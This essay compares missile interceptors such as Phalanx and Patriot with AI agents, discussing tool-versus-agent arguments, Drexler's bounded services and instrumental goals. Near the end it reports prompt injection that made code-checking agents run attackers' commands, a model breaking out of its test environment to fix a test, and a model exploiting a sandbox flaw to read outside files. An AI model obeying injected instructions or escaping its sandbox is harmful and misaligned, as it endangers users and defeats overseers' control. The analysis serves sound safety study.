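A tool of this kind is only as safe as its user's ability to judge the advice. In *Tools versus agents*, Stuart Armstrong imagines an AI that is asked to prevent human suffering and finds two plans, one to kill everybody and one to cure all disease. Armstrong worries that the AI's summary of a plan could leave out the drawback that matters most to people. The crew that shot down the Tornado in 2003 had a summary like that, because their screen did not show how broad the criteria behind the missile symbol were.

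Gwern Branwen replied to Karnofsky in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that tools would lose out to agents for two reasons, one of which is speed. If a computer takes 2 seconds to work out an engagement and an operator takes 8 seconds to approve it, an instant computer would cut the total only from 10 seconds to 8, while removing the operator would cut it to 2. Branwen expected this pressure to be strong in war, and saw signs that it was already turning the people who oversee American drones into rubber stamps.

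The other reason is that acting helps a system learn. An agent can choose which data to study, which experiment to run and how long to think, so it should become more intelligent than a tool that doesn't make these choices. Branwen adds that an agent can always do a tool's job by declining to act.

The history of interceptors supports the argument about speed, since navies took the operator out of Phalanx's last step decades ago to save time. It gives less support to Branwen's further remark that agents want more agency. Phalanx has gained sensors and new kinds of target since the 1980s, but nobody has given it a wider goal, and on some ships a central command system now controls it. Once the operator's delay is gone, speed gives no reason to hand over anything else to the machine. Phalanx doesn't learn, so its history cannot test the argument about learning.

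Karnofsky's forecast has not done well for AI in general. *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?* treats it as a concrete, checkable prediction. If Anyone Builds It's *Aren’t AIs just tools?* points out that the leading AI companies now deliberately build agents because their customers want them.

### Drexler's services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, suggested a different way to limit AI. Machines could act, but each would provide a bounded service, a set task done with limited resources in limited time. His main example is machine translation. The system receives a text, returns it in another language and stops, with no goal concerning what happens to the translation.

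Drexler thought that enough services of this kind, including services that develop new ones, could together do anything a superintelligent agent could. He called this "comprehensive AI services". Agents would be one product among many, and no single system would need a goal as broad as "cure cancer". People would split such a project into research, testing and clinical work, and would oversee the steps that affect patients.

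#### Missiles and strategy

Drexler divided decisions by how much time they allow. In what he called tactical tasks, such as guiding a missile or trading shares, speed and precision matter so much that a side refusing machine control may lose. He noted that computers already react faster than people when launching defensive missiles.

Strategic decisions allow more time, have higher stakes and often lack clear criteria. Drexler saw little reason for people to hand these decisions to machines, because a machine that could make an excellent decision could also suggest several excellent options and let people choose. A strategy developed slowly can still provide for fast action. American planners revised their nuclear strategy over decades, and it includes the option of an immediate strike.

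This is close to how crews already use interceptors. People decide over hours or years what to defend and which mode to use, and the machine chooses the target and when to fire. But the two levels can be directly connected. In 2003, an order meant only as preparation released the missile that destroyed the F/A-18.

Drexler also supposed that a leader short of time could scan a menu of good options and quickly choose one by instinct. Patriot crews have been in a similar position, and Hawley's research on automation bias suggests that people under such pressure mostly accept the machine's first option. Drexler's proposal is safer for decisions that leave time to think. The crew that fired on the Tornado had a minute to decide. That decision was tactical by Drexler's division, and a machine acting alone on the same classification of the aircraft would also have fired.

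#### Why rationality can be trivial

Some arguments about dangerous AI rely on a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern about choices between gambles. The theorem applies to agents whose choices meet a few consistency conditions. For example, an agent that prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. Such an agent behaves as if it gave every outcome a number, called its utility, and always took the gamble with the highest average utility. The theorem does not show that every capable AI will be a single-minded maximizer.

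Drexler replied that the theorem's requirement is easy to meet. A system violates it only if no possible utility function fits its choices. A system that never acts therefore meets it, and so does one that acts only once, because it makes no second choice that could contradict the first.

Patriot's queue, which always puts the more important place first, is a less extreme example. Suppose a fire unit with one missile left faces two bombers, and never launches with less than a 50 percent chance of a kill, an invented figure. In the hardest case, the unit must then choose between a 50 percent chance of saving the important place and a certainty of saving the other. A utility maximizer would agree with the queue if

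0.5 × value of the important place > 1 × value of the other place

so it would have to value each priority level at more than twice the level below. Over eight levels, priority 1 would be worth more than 2⁷ = 128 times as much as priority 8.

An observer could therefore describe Patriot as a rational agent with firm values, although its computer only sorts a list. This description depends on the minimum chance of a kill required for launch. Without that threshold, the system would prefer even a one-in-a-billion chance of saving the airfield to a certainty of saving the depot, which would violate continuity, one of the theorem's conditions. In this example, passing the test of rationality does not show how far the system would go to get what it "values".

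#### The exception to self-preservation

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2014 that agents with very different final goals would pursue many of the same intermediate goals, such as survival and getting more resources, because these help with almost anything. Drexler accepted this for final goals that concern the distant future, but thought that a system translating one sentence would only waste effort by pursuing survival or more resources.

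Drexler expected most services to avoid destroying themselves, as a self-driving car does, but noted that "missiles are an exception". A homing missile is a useful counterexample. It pursues its target skillfully but has no tendency to preserve itself, since a successful interception destroys it.

The fire unit is a better test because it survives its engagements. This table applies Bostrom's five intermediate goals to Patriot and the people around it.

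| Intermediate goal | Patriot fire unit | People around it |
|---|---|---|
| Survival | Defends itself only by rule | Crews protect and repair it |
| Keeping its goals unchanged | Does nothing; the crew can change its settings | The Army controls the software |
| Becoming more intelligent | Does nothing | Programmers write new versions |
| Better technology | Does nothing | Manufacturers develop new missiles |
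| More resources | Fires what is loaded | Crews reload and governments buy more |

Patriot has improved a great deal since the 1980s, though the system does not aim to improve itself. Drexler called such tendencies of a whole system "tropisms", after the way a plant grows toward light. He thought attributing them to a single will was as misleading as saying that an economy has one. Kenton and colleagues, who count a device and the process that made it together as an agent, would be more willing to make that attribution.

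#### What narrow design leaves out

Drexler argued that optimizing a system strictly for a task can make it safer. A race car can't carry a busload of passengers and a bus can't set a speed record, because designers leave out abilities that the task doesn't need and that would use up resources. Developers who consider the cost of computing likewise have a reason to remove any knowledge and planning ability that a service doesn't use.

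Phalanx is a very clear example of a narrow design. This removes the danger that the gun will do something elaborate, but the gun can still fire at the wrong object because it can't recognize friendly jets.

#### Defensive services

Drexler hoped that advanced AI could also provide security against hostile AI systems, so that people could live alongside agents that did not share their values. Designers would run contests between simulated attackers and defenders. They would then deploy the defenses well before any threat appeared, with ample resources, and monitor for dangerous physical capabilities.

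As in this plan, people prepare interceptors in advance to counter a known type of attack. But Drexler imagined giving defenders an arbitrarily large advantage in resources, while a Phalanx holds about 20 seconds of ammunition, and in one recent test Patriot fired two interceptors at one missile. Interceptors can also support an attack, since the same gun protects a ship that is guarding a convoy and one that is shelling a coast. Drexler was aware of this problem and wanted security services that were impartial and could not support an attack.

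#### Second thoughts and critics

Large language models, trained on huge collections of text, surprised Drexler. He had expected many specialized systems, but a single model could translate, write software and answer medical questions. In 2023 he still thought his general picture fit the facts, since companies adapt general models to particular roles. But he conceded that general agents might be easier to build than he had supposed, and that a language model could play the part of a dangerous agent if someone prompted it to.

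Some early critics had also doubted that defenders would have time to prepare if one country made a secret advance in computing. Another pointed out that it is easy to call a program's goal narrow if the program does one job and returns to its earlier state, but harder if it keeps information between jobs. Even an interceptor can have this problem. The battery at Dhahran carried its clock error from one hour to the next, and after 100 hours it no longer behaved as it had when its crew switched it on.

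### Four limits

"Bounded" can refer to several different things about a system. It helps to separate four:

- *Goal*: what the system works toward, how well it must do it, and by when.
- *Action space*: the set of things it can do.
- *Planning horizon*: how far ahead it considers the results of its actions.
- *Knowledge*: what it can represent about the world.

Ngo's list of agency traits overlaps with these, but a system limited in one trait may not be limited in another. A chess program has a narrow goal, a few dozen legal moves at a time and no knowledge beyond the board, yet it may look many moves ahead. Drexler argued that a system can have very broad knowledge and still do one bounded task. His translator works on one text at a time, but it would translate better if it knew about sports, chemistry and why people lie.

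| Limit | Phalanx | Patriot fire unit | Translation service | Language-model agent guarding a network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Hit what meets its criteria | Protect listed places from qualifying targets | Translate this text | Whatever the user asks |
| Action space | Point the gun, fire or hold | Choose a launcher and a moment, steer, hold | Produce text | Any command its account allows |
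| Planning horizon | About a minute | A few minutes | One text | Hours or more |
| Knowledge | Tracks and settings | Tracks, places and missiles | Very broad | Very broad |

A bounded agent is a system that passes some minimal test of agency and is limited in all four ways. Phalanx and Patriot both pass Franklin and Graesser's broad test from 1996, and their limits come from how engineers built them, not from rules forbidding them to do other things.

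The definition of a bounded agent should require that the system cannot widen its own limits by acting, since every agent is limited, people included. A person can widen those limits by studying, buying equipment, finding allies or taking up new aims. Nothing Phalanx can do with its gun would give it another sensor or a longer plan. Drexler built a similar condition into his scheme by leaving it to developers to expand a service's abilities.

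### Is it only a controller?

In engineering, a controller is a device that measures something, compares it with a desired value and acts to reduce the difference. A thermostat is a simple controller, and Phalanx's closed-loop spotting also works this way. A skeptic could say that "bounded agent" is only a grander name for a controller.

A person sets a thermostat's desired temperature. In Phalanx, one part of the machine ranks up to six objects and picks one, and another part aims the gun at it. So the mount as a whole, unlike a thermostat, selects what to pursue.

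An elevator also selects what to pursue. Its controller uses fixed rules to decide which floor to serve first, then feedback to stop the car level with the floor. If Phalanx is a bounded agent because it selects what to pursue, the elevator is one too. If the minimal test is Franklin and Graesser's, which does not require selection, even a thermostat qualifies.

So the skeptic is right that the term doesn't pick out a new kind of machine. It is useful mainly for comparison. An engineer repairing a Phalanx needs only the word "controller", which describes how the device works. Someone choosing between a Phalanx-like defense and a language-model agent needs to know what each could do if it went wrong, and the four limits describe that.

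### A narrow goal and enormous means

Around 1990, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky told Drexler that a machine with a narrow goal could end up pursuing a vast one. A machine whose only goal was to play the best possible chess could play better with more computing power, so it might try to turn every resource within reach into chess-playing machinery.

The trouble comes from the words "best possible". Suppose each interceptor has an 80 percent chance of destroying a target, independently of the others. The chance that the target survives falls with each shot:

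| Interceptors fired | Chance that the target survives |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 2 | 4% |
| 3 | 0.8% |
| 4 | 0.16% |

A system told to reach at least a 95 percent chance of stopping a drone fires two missiles and stops. If it were told to make the chance as high as possible, it would always have a reason to fire another, so it would empty its launchers at that one drone and, if it could, order more missiles. Drexler's reply to Minsky is along these lines. A goal with a deadline, a budget and a standard for what is good enough gives a system no reason to take over the world, however intelligent it is.

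That reply works if people write the standard correctly, but relying on the goal alone is risky. Armstrong describes in *Tools want to become agents* how an advisory system asked for the best plan within its owner's resources might identify itself as the most powerful of those resources and recommend that the owner let it act. Patriot's computer could not do this even with a badly written goal, because its recommendations can only name targets. An interceptor's main safeguard is therefore its limited action space, and its narrow goal is a second one.

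### An enemy who thinks

Attackers try to defeat interceptors by releasing decoys, changing course and striking in waves, so a defender that doesn't plan ahead may lose to an attacker that does. If so, competition should push defensive machines out of the bounded category.

Suppose a Patriot fire unit has 16 interceptors, fires two at each target and always hits. Ten cheap drones arrive, followed ten minutes later by four ballistic missiles.

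| Policy | Drones stopped | Ballistic missiles stopped | What gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire at everything as it arrives | 8 | 0 | 2 drones, 4 ballistic missiles |
| Hold 8 interceptors back | 4 | 4 | 6 drones |

Six weapons get through under either policy, but the first policy lets in the ones with the larger warheads. Holding interceptors back requires predicting what the enemy will do next, so somebody has to plan. The planner need not be the machine, because a commander who expects a second wave can order the reserve beforehand. Engineers and commanders likewise had to respond when bomber pilots learned to beat the M-9 predictor.

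This division of labor depends on the enemy having few options during the engagement. A missile ten seconds from a ship can swerve or release a decoy, but the enemy cannot introduce a new kind of weapon in that time. Physical limits keep the problem small enough for fixed rules, and people have months between attacks to revise them. Interceptors are a poor model for defensive AI where an attacker can try new methods every few seconds, as in an attack on a computer network. There the defender has a much stronger reason to give the machine broad knowledge and a longer planning horizon.

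### Limits by construction and limits by permission

Some limits exist because a system lacks an ability, and others because it lacks permission to use one. A Phalanx gun cannot turn toward the ship's own structure where a mechanical stop blocks it. A Patriot fire unit under "weapons hold" could launch at a hostile aircraft, and only a setting prevents it. The launchers that killed the F/A-18's pilot were also limited by permission, because they were on standby until a single order changed that.

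Limits by permission also vary in strength. Drexler pointed out that some operating systems come with mathematical proofs that programs cannot get around certain restrictions. A restriction proved this way is much stronger than an instruction not to do something, but the proof covers only the properties that somebody thought to prove.

The latest language models depend heavily on limits by permission. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products that share an underlying model. Fable, which anyone can use, has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Organizations that want to use Mythos for security or medical research have to apply. This arrangement would not make sense for Phalanx, which has no dangerous knowledge to withhold.

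Companies also train models to stay within limits, which makes violations less likely but still possible. *Aren't AIs just tools?* warns that training for effectiveness tends to make AI more driven, and mentions an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment to fix a broken test. Programmers wrote the rules for Phalanx and Patriot, so the warning doesn't apply to them unless a later version learns its own rules.

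### Language models as defenders

Companies now offer language-model agents for cyber defense, for example to check whether outside software is safe to use. Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute showed that an attacker could exploit these checks through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material that the model reads. Agents built on models from Anthropic and OpenAI ran an attacker's commands on the user's machine when asked to check untrusted code.

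AI Now attributes the weakness to the design of language models, which cannot reliably separate instructions from data. It thinks limiting an agent's autonomy will not fully solve the problem, and neither will human approval, because tired or hurried people approve too much. It advises against using such agents in cyber defense, national security and critical infrastructure. The demonstration shows that the attack is possible, not how often it would succeed, so it does not support this advice in every case, though defenders do have to plan for attackers who keep trying.

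Enemies can deceive interceptors too. Chaff can make a Phalanx shoot at the wrong thing, as it did in 1991, but no radar echo can make the gun do anything except point, fire or hold. By contrast, an attacker who takes over a language-model agent can do anything the agent's account allows, possibly including switching off other defenses.

An agent may also exceed its limits without any attacker. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 had overreached in fewer than 0.01 percent of monitored outputs, and that the model was trying to finish the user's task, not pursuing an independent goal. An outside tester also saw it exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, to read files outside. Anthropic rated that incident as low in severity. These cases resemble Minsky's chess player on a small scale, since the model pursued a narrow task by means that nobody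 had allowed.

The next version was apparently less likely to leave the sandbox in controlled tests, according to Kovacs (2026) in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*.

A low rate is still a different thing from a limit. Suppose that a model stepped outside its sandbox in 1 percent of its tasks, an invented figure. Over a hundred independent tasks, the chance that it would do so at least once would be

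1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

Phalanx cannot use somebody else's password, so no one needs to test whether it will. But a system can stay within its limits and still be unsafe. In 2003, Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft while doing only what its designers had built it to do.

A model can also do better than others on one measure and worse on another. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports tests of the model as an agent without the extra safeguards that the company adds for customers. Of the models tested, it helped most often with legitimate security work and refused malicious requests least often. Defenders want that help, but attackers can use the same knowledge, a problem that hardly arises with a radar-directed gun such as Phalanx.

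A possible compromise is to let a language model study an attack and propose a response, but let only a small fixed program act on it, by blocking or unblocking a connection. This follows Drexler's idea of building broad abilities out of narrow parts, and it puts a firm limit on the part that could do harm. AI Now's warning still partly applies, because it also covers agents whose output feeds an automatic system without proper checks or informs decisions about safety. An attacker who fooled the model could not make the program copy a hospital's patient records, but could still make it cut off the hospital's own staff, much as Phalanx could fire on a friendly jet.
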